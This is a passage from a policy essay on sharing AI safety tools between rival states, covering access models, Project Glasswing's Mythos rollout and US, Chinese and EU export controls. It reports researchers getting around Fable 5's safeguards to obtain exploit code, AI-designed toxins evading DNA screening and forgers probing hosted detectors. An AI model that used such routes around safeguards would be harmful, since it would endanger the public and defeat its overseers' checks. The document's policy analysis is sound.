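Feaver (1992) warns in *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* that locks can encourage new nuclear states to keep their weapons at higher readiness. A state that stores its warheads in pieces already has good protection against a rogue officer. If having locks leads it to keep the weapons assembled and spread them among frontline units, each weapon is harder to misuse than an unlocked one in the same place, but the arsenal as a whole may be closer to use.

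*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a mathematical model to study when competing states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A capable laggard facing a very hostile rival may use it while still behind.

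Sharing a safety tool can increase the danger to other countries if it leads a government to use a risky system it would otherwise leave off. Suppose each use of the system gives the government 1 unit of benefit, while an accident would cause 1,500 units of harm to that government and 8,000 to other countries. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per use, the government's expected harm is 1.5 units, which exceeds the benefit, so it leaves the system off. If the tool halves the risk, the government's expected harm falls to 0.75 units and it starts using the system. Other countries, which faced no danger from the system before, now face 4 units of expected harm per use.

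A safety tool is most likely to backfire with a government that has been holding back from using an AI system for fear of accidents. A government that would use the system anyway has less room to respond by using it more, so the tool mostly makes each use safer. This can make the case for helping a reckless rival stronger than the case for helping a cautious neutral state.

The effect also varies between tools. A signed hotline gives neither side much reason to move forces closer to the border, but a government might put an AI model into its air defenses because the model passed a test. A state that shares a tool could ask for restraint in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because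 each side would lose by breaking it.

### Matching the form of access to the risk

Each of the following forms of access limits some kinds of misuse and leaves others.

| Form of access | What the recipient gets | Misuse it limits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea only | A description or a finding | Exposure of secrets | Helps only a recipient with engineers who can act on it |
| Open release | All the code and documents, like everyone else | Sabotage, because anyone can inspect it | Nobody can take it back |
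| Hosted service | Answers from a tool that the owner runs | Copying and close study of the tool | The owner can see the questions and cut off service |
| Tiered access | More or less of the tool, depending on need and trust | Wide spread of the most dangerous parts | One careless member can leak it, and outsiders go without |
| Joint construction | A tool that both sides built | Hidden functions | Slow, and each side learns how the other works |
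| Neutral third body | Access on terms that an outside organization applies | Favoritism and sudden cutoffs | Everyone has to trust the organization |

The United States gave the Soviet Union only the idea of coded nuclear locks. In software, the equivalent of sharing an idea is often sharing a single finding. ChinaTechNews' *AI-Built "WeWorm" Threat Exposed as Tencent Patches WeChat Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Calif, a California security company, used an AI model to find a flaw in the calling feature of WeChat, China's main messaging app, in two days. Within another week, the company had built a worm, a self-spreading program, that could take over an account through a call the victim never answered.

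Calif reported the flaw to Tencent, WeChat's owner, in July 2026, and Tencent fixed it. China got the protection without the American company's methods or its model. As the US-China technology expert Samm Sacks says in Capelouto (2026), *Why we can't rely on governments to handle AI safety*, "cyber vulnerabilities don't map neatly onto state borders". A finding also loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the fix. But the recipient has to rely on the finder to report everything it finds.

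Open release suits tools whose safety does not depend on secrecy. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a new encryption standard. It published 15 candidates, let experts from many countries try to break them for about two years, and in 2000 chose a Belgian design, now called the Advanced Encryption Standard. Rivals of the United States use it too, because they can examine every step. Open release protects against sabotage only if outsiders can also check how the designers made their choices. They could not do this for the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, another published American standard.

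### INTELSAT's satellites as a service

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and wanted other countries to benefit from them, partly to win friends in the Cold War. But satellites could improve a foreign army's communications, and a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit is similar to a long-range missile.

The American solution was to offer satellite service without sharing the rockets. In 1964 a group of mostly Western countries founded INTELSAT, whose members jointly owned its satellites. Members built their own ground stations, and American and British engineers taught them how at workshops. The United States kept control of the launches. A 1971 agreement allowed INTELSAT to provide specialized services only for nonmilitary purposes.

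The INTELSAT arrangement gave many poorer countries international telephone and television links far sooner than they could have built their own. It may also have slowed the spread of military satellites, since a country that could buy cheap service had fewer commercial customers to help pay for its own network. INTELSAT eventually had well over 60 members and became a private company in 2001.

Even the ground stations had military uses. In 1972 US Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected to selling one to China because it could improve the Chinese army's internal communications. The Soviet Union set up a competing organization, Intersputnik. France and Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite, and the United States agreed only if they did not use it commercially. That restriction strengthened the case in Europe for an independent rocket, and Ariane first flew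 in 1979. Providing a service can discourage others from building the dangerous part themselves, but they have a reason to build it if the provider uses its control to protect its own business.

An AI service also has to keep customers from copying the model through its answers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in how OpenAI's service compressed long conversations. Researchers at Xint, a security company, moved a model's reasoning traces, the intermediate steps of its work, from one model to another. A rival could have used such traces to train its own model more cheaply.

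A forger can attack a hosted detector by altering a fake and resubmitting it until it passes. If each altered version has an independent 5% chance of passing, ten tries give the forger a 40% chance of success and 100 tries give more than 99%. The owner can limit the number of submissions, and can return a yes or no instead of a score so that the forger can't tell whether a rejected version came closer to passing.

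### Screening DNA orders without revealing the hazard list

Companies that make DNA to order can check customers' requests against a list of dangerous sequences. The companies don't want to reveal their customers' research, and whoever keeps the list doesn't want to reveal what is on it. SecureDNA, a nonprofit in Switzerland, offers a free screening system that hides both. American, Chinese and European cryptographers designed the method together, so researchers from rival countries have already cooperated on a tool of this kind.

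The company's computer cuts an order into short fragments and turns each one into a number. A toy version keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose a fragment becomes the number 4.

1. The company disguises the number by squaring it, and sends 16.
2. SecureDNA's server applies its secret key, which here means cubing the number. 16³ is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 2, and the server sends back 2.
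3. The company removes its disguise by raising 2 to the sixth power. The result is 64, which leaves a remainder of 18.

The sixth power undoes the squaring because 4¹², like 4 itself, leaves a remainder of 4. The company therefore gets the scrambled form of its original fragment, since 4³ is also 64. SecureDNA scrambles its hazards with the same key, so if 18 is on the scrambled list, the fragment matches a hazard. The server received only 16, and the company never learned the key. In the real system the numbers are enormous, the disguise changes each time, and several servers hold parts of the key, so breaking into one does not reveal the list.

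A customer who suspects that a sequence is on the list can still submit it and see whether the system flags it, so the operator has to know its users and limit their queries. The encryption also does nothing about a DNA company that chooses not to screen.

The same mathematics could let a state check whether a file matches a secret library of known fakes. It works less well for evaluations, because the tester has to show the model a question to get an answer.

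### Microsoft's toxin data and a neutral keeper

In October 2025 a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz published a study of whether AI-designed toxins could get past DNA screening. The team used freely available software to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, entirely on computers. Screening programs missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers spent months working with the programs' makers on fixes, after which the programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work as toxins.

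Other scientists needed the data to check the results and improve screening, but it could also have helped someone evade the programs. The researchers therefore gave the data and code to IBBIS, a biosecurity organization in Geneva. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are and why they want the material, and experts decide whether to approve them. The material is divided into tiers, with stricter conditions for the more hazardous parts. Microsoft paid into a fund to keep the arrangement going.

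This is tiered access run by a third party. Microsoft might refuse access to a competitor, and the US government might refuse a Chinese laboratory for reasons unrelated to biology. IBBIS has less reason to do either, but it grew out of work by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organization, and Chinese officials might not consider it neutral. A body that held tests for both the United States and China would probably need money and reviewers from both countries.

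### Building the tool together

Britain and Norway began working in 2007 on a way to confirm that a sealed container held a nuclear weapon. Norwegian inspectors needed to be able to trust the result, but Britain could not let them learn how the weapon worked. Together, the two countries designed an "information barrier", a device that measured the radiation from the container and showed only a green or a red light. Because Norwegians had helped build it, they could be more confident that Britain had not rigged the light. The two countries used a harmless stand-in for the warhead in their early exercises.

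An AI version could be a sealed computer. One country would load its model, the other would load its secret test questions, and the computer would display only the final score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations suggesting that such a computer can keep test data private. Reporting the result for each question would be riskier, because a developer could use those results to work out what the test covered.

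Joint work takes time. ITER, an international fusion project whose members include the United States, Russia and China, is nine years behind schedule, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Working side by side also creates opportunities for sabotage, which joint construction is meant to prevent. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing shared verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in them. The design of a sealed testing computer can be developed this way while the model and the questions inside it stay secret.

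### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It would let selected organizations use the model to repair their own systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

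Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22, according to a progress update on the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding them had become easier than repairing them. Repairs to widely used programs also help people in countries without access. For example, *Eurogroup Demands Mythos Access As Anthropic AI Finds OS Zero-Days* reports that one pass over Mozilla's Firefox browser found 271 flaws, which Mozilla patched for everyone.

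#### Who was left out

Early access to Anthropic's Mythos went to selected American and British organizations, CPO Magazine reported. European officials complained within weeks. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). His colleague Michael Theurer said European banks needed the model to protect themselves against attacks by similar models, according to Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). On April 28, a European Commission spokesman confirmed that it still had no access, as ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reports.

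Not every regulator wanted access expanded as quickly as possible. Switzerland's FINMA warned that broad access could itself endanger the financial system if banks could not handle the flaws the model found. That concern is fair, because a bank that learns of 1,000 flaws but has enough staff to repair only 50 is left with a list of 950 open flaws that attackers could steal and use.

Telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarizes a *New York Times* report that a representative of a Chinese think tank also pressed Anthropic for access, at an unofficial meeting in Singapore. The company refused. American officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the White House was alarmed to hear of it.

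*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and an OpenAI model as risks to his country's critical infrastructure. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a Chinese view that Washington seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and imposes restrictions when the lead is large. Washington's refusal to share advanced nuclear locks in the 1990s would fit that view, although its long cooperation with a much weaker Russia would not.

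#### Who decided

Anthropic chose the members, but the White House also influenced the choice. In late April it opposed a plan to expand access to about 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials worried Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all. The NSA was among the existing users. Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

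A month later the company expanded the program anyway, after what it called close collaboration with the government and others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health systems. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members this way is close to the weakest-link advice to look for the largest remaining risk, but it favors organizations with many users over small countries with poor defenses.

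The new members included ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Business Today (2026) reported that India was one of the countries added. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members. Pakistani officials would therefore have known that organizations in India had the model, but not which ones, or whether any in Pakistan did. Keeping members' names secret makes them harder to target, but it also makes rivals more likely to suspect that a defensive program is helping the other side attack.

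Each new member also adds a way for the model to leak. If each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of letting in an unauthorized user, the chance of at least one breach in a given year is about 5% with 50 members and 18% with 200. Small groups can have breaches too. Just Security mentions reports that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos while the program was still new.

#### Losing access

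Members learned in June how quickly a government can interrupt a hosted service. The Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it feared that attackers could get around their safeguards. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by suspending both models for everyone. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos first. Wider access returned about two weeks after the ban began.

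Those two weeks support a warning in Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) that siding with a superpower does not guarantee a country access to the best models in a crisis. A foreign bank that had built its defenses around Mythos 5 would still have been without it after American competitors had regained access. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run this kind of work. Such a body could apply its rules more evenly, but Washington could still shut the model off as long as it ran on American computers.

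#### From one list to three tiers

Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 in August through other security companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On October 6 it replaced its single level of access for security professionals with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

- *Defense Access* is for repairing flaws, studying malicious software and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply, and the company aims to answer in two days.
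- *Red Team Access* is for organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to test them. It covers up to 75 people per organization, who must pass background checks.
- *Specialized Access* is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. It covers up to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Project Glasswing's members moved into this tier.

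Tiers improve on a single list because a hospital that wants to repair its software no longer has to qualify for access to the most dangerous abilities. But they do not settle who should judge a foreign applicant. A power company in a country on poor terms with Washington would need American approval to test its own grid with the full model.

The program also allows a "managed service", in which a security company's staff use the model for a customer, who receives only the finished work. This is the closest thing in the program to INTELSAT. A small country's central bank could have its software checked without its own staff using the model. But the bank would have to show its code to an outside company, and a government that feared American spying might prefer to leave the flaws in place.

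Exclusion works only for a while. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes a founder of the Chinese company Z.ai who expected China to have such a model before the end of 2026. It also cites a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. If they impose them, American and European defenders may be asking for access to Chinese models.

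Countries left out of the program need patches before such models spread, but publishing a patch can briefly put them at greater risk. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who has not updated. ENISA told S&P Global that existing ways of disclosing and repairing flaws could become "structurally inadequate". For a state with few security staff, help installing updates quickly may be more useful than a place in the program, and it carries almost none of the four risks.

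## Getting a transfer through export controls

An American laboratory that wants to give a safety tool to a foreign government must comply with export controls, laws that require a government license before certain goods, software or know-how go abroad. The laws cover gifts as well as sales, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Most signing tools and detectors need no license, but hacking tests and biology questions sometimes do. Even a harmless program may need one if the recipient is on a US blacklist.

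### Five questions for an American sender

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains what they cover. A sender has five questions to answer:

1. *Is the item controlled?* The Commerce Control List gives a classification number to each type of sensitive item. Anything that the EAR cover but the list does not mention is called EAR99 and can go to most countries without a license.
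2. *Has someone already published it?* The EAR do not apply to unclassified software or technology that anyone can get and freely pass on, apart from some encryption software and files for making gun parts.
3. *Who will receive it?* License requirements differ by country. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organizations it considers a risk, and many of them cannot receive even EAR99 items without a license.
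4. *What will the recipient do with it?* A sender who knows that an item will help make weapons of mass destruction, or serve certain military or intelligence purposes, may need a license for an item that is otherwise uncontrolled.
5. *Will a foreign national get access to it inside the United States?* Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national there is a "deemed export" to that person's country.

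If an engineer at a California laboratory shows a visiting Kenyan tester the source code of a controlled hacking tool on a screen, US law treats this as an export to Kenya, called a deemed export. Letting her run the program without seeing its source code would not be a deemed export. The person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines the country, so a Chinese-born scientist who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

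Some kinds of help with a tool can require a license even after the tool is published. The EAR separately restrict what Americans anywhere in the world may do to support foreign weapons programs and some military intelligence agencies. An American engineer could publish a testing program online and still need a license to train a Chinese military intelligence unit to use it.

The Entity List includes organizations that matter for AI safety. In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted talks between Chinese and Western safety researchers. Sending either one an unpublished test would require a license.

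Ownership makes the third question harder. According to *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS had long applied such controls only to the organizations it named. In September 2025 it extended them to companies at least half owned by listed organizations, but it later suspended the change during trade talks with China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. A laboratory owned by a listed institute might therefore be able to receive a detector without a license in December 2026 but not in late January 2027.

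### Published software, signatures and standards

Publication is the simplest legal route for a tool that needn't be secret. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, posting software on a public website counts as publication, as does distributing it without restrictions at an open conference. Once a detector is public, a listed Chinese institute can download it like anyone else.

The exemption for published material does not cover tiered access, where only approved users can get a tool and they may not pass it on. Similarly, research results that scientists intend to publish are outside the EAR, but any technology or software they decide to withhold is subject to it. A university that publishes a paper about a test but withholds the questions has to check whether it may send them abroad.

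The exemption for published information can favor the less careful choice. A scientist may need a license to send unclassified biology questions to one vetted foreign laboratory, but not to post them publicly online. The exemption has good reasons behind it, because it protects scientific publishing and free speech, but it isn't based on how dangerous the information is.

Encryption has special rules because the United States once treated strong encryption as a weapon. The current controls mainly cover cryptography that keeps data secret. They exclude digital signatures, authentication and checks that nobody has altered a file, so a program that only signs messages and verifies signatures is normally outside them.

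But many cryptographic programs both sign and encrypt, and a crisis hotline needs both. The developer can publish the source code, and since 2021 has had to notify BIS and the NSA only if the code uses nonstandard cryptography. Unpublished code may qualify for a license exception or need a license. Sellers of some unpublished encryption products offered as downloads must block internet addresses belonging to most foreign governments, which would exclude a crisis hotline's intended users.

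Engineers from rival countries can also work together on public standards. After the United States put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American companies were unsure what their engineers could say at standards meetings that Huawei attended. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rules several times, most recently in 2024. According to *U.S. Government Removes Export Control Barriers for U.S. Companies*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, releasing qualifying information for standards work now requires no license, even when the recipients are listed organizations or representatives of embargoed countries.

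The export rule for standards work applies only if the standard is public or the participants intend to publish it. The information they share must also be EAR99, fall under only the lightest controls, or belong to a few permitted categories, which include much cryptography. Engineers from American and listed Chinese organizations could therefore write a public format for signed crisis messages together. The rule would not cover work on a secret format.

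### Information about nuclear weapons

Questions that test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon come under the Atomic Energy Act, which also came up in the arguments over sharing nuclear locks. The act restricts information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons from the moment anyone creates it, even if the author never worked for the government. People often call such information "born secret."

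Information can remain restricted even after it has been published. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on how much the law covers. A tester who assembles nuclear weapon questions from library books therefore cannot assume the result is legal to share.

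The United States can share some of this information with allies under special agreements, such as its 1958 agreement with Britain. A small state without such an agreement would have to ask American testers to examine its model and report what they are allowed to disclose.

### The Wassenaar control on "intrusion software"

Export rules can easily restrict defensive work, as a control aimed at spyware did. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China, to coordinate their export control lists, though each member writes its own law. In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software," after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

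The definition of intrusion software covers software that evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and then takes data or makes the computer run instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because otherwise a victim who traveled abroad with an infected phone would have been exporting a controlled item.

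Companies that test security also use such systems. A tester breaks into a bank's network with the bank's permission, often using tools that do the same things as a spyware seller's. The control on technology caused even more difficulty. If a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German program, the German company may need to know exactly how an attack would work before it can fix the flaw, but that explanation could also teach someone to build intrusion software.

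In May 2015 BIS proposed requiring a license to send these items to any country except Canada. It received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Google wrote that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. Other companies objected that their security staff in different countries could not discuss an attack while it was happening. BIS never put the proposal into effect, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate the text.

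In December 2017, Wassenaar's members made the first important correction by exempting technology that people exchange to report or fix a flaw, or to respond to a cyberattack. In October 2021, BIS issued its own version of the controls, with an exception that lets most cybersecurity items go to most countries. The exception is narrower for governments and others in countries of concern, and a sender cannot use it if they know the recipient plans to break into computers without permission. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

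There is some evidence that the control has caused harm. In 2015, Japan's version of it led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw its support from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that rewarded researchers for finding flaws. The contest's organizer told reporters that the company had spent more than $1 million on legal research. That year, a British student left attack code out of his published dissertation, citing both the Wassenaar rules and his university's ethics requirements.

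But the law had not made the contest impossible, since it returned to Tokyo in 2016 under a new sponsor, before Wassenaar's members had corrected the text. The objections to the American proposal were mostly predictions about a rule that never took effect. There is no public count of the repairs that the controls delayed in countries that did adopt them. The evidence of benefit is weak too. Italy gave Hacking Team, one of the spyware companies that had prompted the original concern, broad permission to export, and withdrew it only in 2016.

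The 2017 exemptions cover only some AI testing. They let a laboratory that finds a software flaw using an AI model tell the software's maker how the attack works. But a laboratory has no flaw to report when it sends a hacking test abroad to measure a model's ability, so it may have to rely on the broader American exception.

### Rules on AI models

The United States first controlled AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in January 2025. The control covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies had until May 15 to comply, according to the legal news site JD Supra, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which also limited exports of AI chips. The rule did not prevent anyone from sharing ordinary detectors, since a detector trained with 10²⁰ operations would have used a millionth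 of the threshold.

The announcement left the 2025 rule in place. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew it on November 19. The withdrawal also removed the classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies no longer have a published computing threshold for determining which weights need a license.

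#### The June 2026 order

By then Commerce had restricted two models without using the weights rule. On June 12 it banned foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by sending Anthropic a letter that imposed a license requirement. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). This was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular transactions. Commerce can send such a letter without first writing a general rule.

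Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require licenses for foreigners everywhere, whatever their country or purpose.

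Treating use of the models as an export was also new, since a hosted model never leaves the company's computers. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters doubted BIS already had that power.

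The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including a Chinese open-weight one, could do the same. The company had a strong incentive to reach that conclusion, but if it is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from them.

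Commerce lifted the order on June 30, a week after Legion, a legal software company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued to overturn it. It is uncertain what persuaded the government. Anthropic says a new filter blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. SC Media UK credits a system for verifying nationality, which Anthropic's announcement does not mention. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the company had changed to address access by foreigners.

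Mayer Brown offers two readings of the letter. In the narrow one, Commerce was concerned only with these models' hacking abilities. The broad one would cover many hosted AI services and remove a legal advantage of sharing a tool as a service. If an answer from a hosted model counts as an export, an American company that checks videos for Pakistan on its own servers might need a license for every result it sends.

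#### Foreign access and computing power

The government has also limited foreign access without a formal order. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers at the government's request. The White House's reported request in September to keep new models from AISI was also informal. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic gave no reason, so this does not show that export controls stopped the test. AISI had tested an OpenAI model before release the previous week.

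Under the November rule, a company needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere if it knows that the center will supply a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million on the government's measure of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each. A joint test with a Chinese laboratory on eight H100s would be far below the threshold, unless the data center already had large Chinese customers.

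The same rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned companies. Singapore's government may now need an American license to buy new chips for its part in the joint tests of AI models.

### Chinese and European controls

A Chinese institute that wants to share a tool abroad has to check China's own export controls. The country's export control law took effect in December 2020, and it also keeps a list of technologies that companies cannot export freely. In August 2020 the government added several kinds of AI to that list, including speech synthesis and software that recommends content to individual users. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to share the methods behind a fake-voice detector would have to check whether those methods included restricted speech technology.

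Chinese rules on software flaws are a more direct obstacle. Since September 2021 they have forbidden people to share undisclosed information about flaws with foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese tester who found a flaw in an American program could warn the company but not AISI. Makers must also report flaws in their products to a Chinese ministry within two days. An American who reports a flaw to Tencent should therefore expect the Chinese government to learn of it, perhaps before a fix is ready.

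China blacklists foreign organizations too. In April 2025 it barred exports of dual-use items to 16 American organizations, then suspended the ban as part of a trade truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports a two-month extension from November 10. Exporters must still apply for a license during the suspension. The Chinese suspension ends at about the same time as the American suspension of restrictions on affiliates, so if trade talks fail, transfers could become harder in both directions in January.

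The European Union's main export control law, from 2021, covers software sent electronically as well as physical goods. National authorities issue the licenses, and general permits cover many exports to close partners such as Japan and the United States. Like the American rules, the EU rules exempt public-domain information and control digital signatures less strictly than encryption. The EU has no general deemed export rule based on nationality, so a French laboratory can usually show its code to a Kenyan visitor in Paris but may need permission to email it to Nairobi.

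European law gives more weight to human rights. Exporters may need a license for a surveillance tool that is not on the control list if the buyer might use it for repression. An ordinary signing library would not normally need a license, but a system built to secretly identify the people who post protest videos might, even if its seller called it a provenance tool.

### Four tools and three recipients

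The following table applies the American rules to four unpublished tools. The ally is a government laboratory in a country with close export control ties to the United States. The small state belongs to no alliance but is not under an embargo. The Chinese institute is on the Entity List, and exporters need a license to send it anything the EAR cover.

| Tool | Ally | Non-aligned small state | Listed Chinese institute |
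|---|---|---|---|
| Signature library without encryption | No license | No license | License, unless released for work on a public standard |
| Weights of an ordinary detector | No license | No license | License |
| Cyber test range with attack tools | Cybersecurity exception usually applies | Exception may apply, but some governments need a license | License, which BIS would probably refuse |
| Restricted biology questions | Often no license | License if they contain controlled technology | License, which BIS would probably refuse |

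These answers are rough, and any of them can change with the facts. For example, if the sender publishes the signature library or the detector, the Chinese institute needs no license. If the sender learns that the small state's army will use the test range to attack a neighbor, the exception no longer applies.

The test range is easier to share in parts. The simulated company network, with its deliberately weak computers, is mostly ordinary software, but the programs for breaking into those computers and controlling them might fall under the intrusion software rules. The sender could provide only the network and let the recipient use attack tools that are already public, as long as nobody intends an illegal attack. Pakistan is on several American lists of countries of concern, but its government might not need a license if it received only the network.

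Someone needs to read the biology questions one by one, because the EAR control technology needed to develop or produce listed pathogens but not necessarily general knowledge of biology. If 12 questions in a set of 200 reveal production steps for a listed pathogen, the laboratory could send the other 188 and apply for a license for the 12, or run the 12 itself on the recipient's model and return only a score. Exports to allies often need no license because members of the Australia Group, more than 40 governments that coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons, get easier treatment.

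### Strict control or an exemption for safety tools

Supporters of strict control can point out that a government cannot take back a file once it has been sent. A license application lets officials look for dangers before the transfer, including ones the sender has no reason to notice. A company may not know that a foreign institute works with a weapons laboratory, or that its own biology questions resemble classified ones. Licensing also gives the government a record of who has the tools.

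A company's own assessment is a poor substitute for that review. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* describes how the United States licensed a plant in 2012 to enrich uranium with lasers, a method that might also have made it easier to build a bomb secretly. The nuclear regulator did not think it was its job to consider the effect on the spread of weapons, and other agencies ignored the issue. The company that wanted the plant reportedly wrote a seven-page assessment, including three pages of its authors' biographies.

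The nuclear record gives less support to a complete refusal to share. Acton contrasts developing a technology and denying it to others with selling it under conditions such as inspections. The United States denied all nuclear technology to foreigners from 1946 to 1954, then began to sell reactors under conditions. Denial can also fail because of theft, as when Iran, Pakistan and North Korea based their centrifuges on stolen European designs. But conditions are harder to enforce on AI tools. Inspectors can measure uranium to check whether any is missing, but a check of that kind would not reveal that a recipient had copied a hacking test.

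Part of the case for an exemption is that licensing can be too slow. An American executive order from 1995 gives agencies up to 90 days to settle most license applications or send them to the president, and requests for more information can pause that deadline. Even a three-week wait would have been too long for a government that needed a new detector during the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan.

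Uncertainty can also discourage senders who need no license. A small nonprofit may not have a lawyer who can distinguish a digital signature tool from controlled encryption, so the safest choice for its staff is to send nothing. There is no well-documented public case in which export controls stopped a signing tool or a detector from reaching a state that needed it, but such cases would be hard to find because a laboratory that gives up before applying for a license leaves no record.

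Whether licensing or an exemption is better depends on the tool. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that laboratories send 100 tools a year, licensing delays each by two months, and each month of delay causes $300,000 in expected harm. The delays then cause $60 million in expected harm a year. Suppose also that an exemption would let through an average of one harmful transfer every two years that officials would have stopped. The exemption is then better if such a transfer does less than $120 million of damage. A leaked detector would probably do much less damage than that, but a test that helped someone make a pathogen could do far more.

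The most obvious abuse of an exemption would be relabeling. A spyware company could add a scoring program to its product and call it an evaluation. A developer could send a powerful model to a foreign data center "for testing" and leave it there. A recipient could set up a safety institute with a respectable name and pass everything it receives to its army. The 2017 Wassenaar exemptions limit the first kind of abuse because they cover particular exchanges, such as telling a software maker about a flaw, rather than everything a seller calls defensive.

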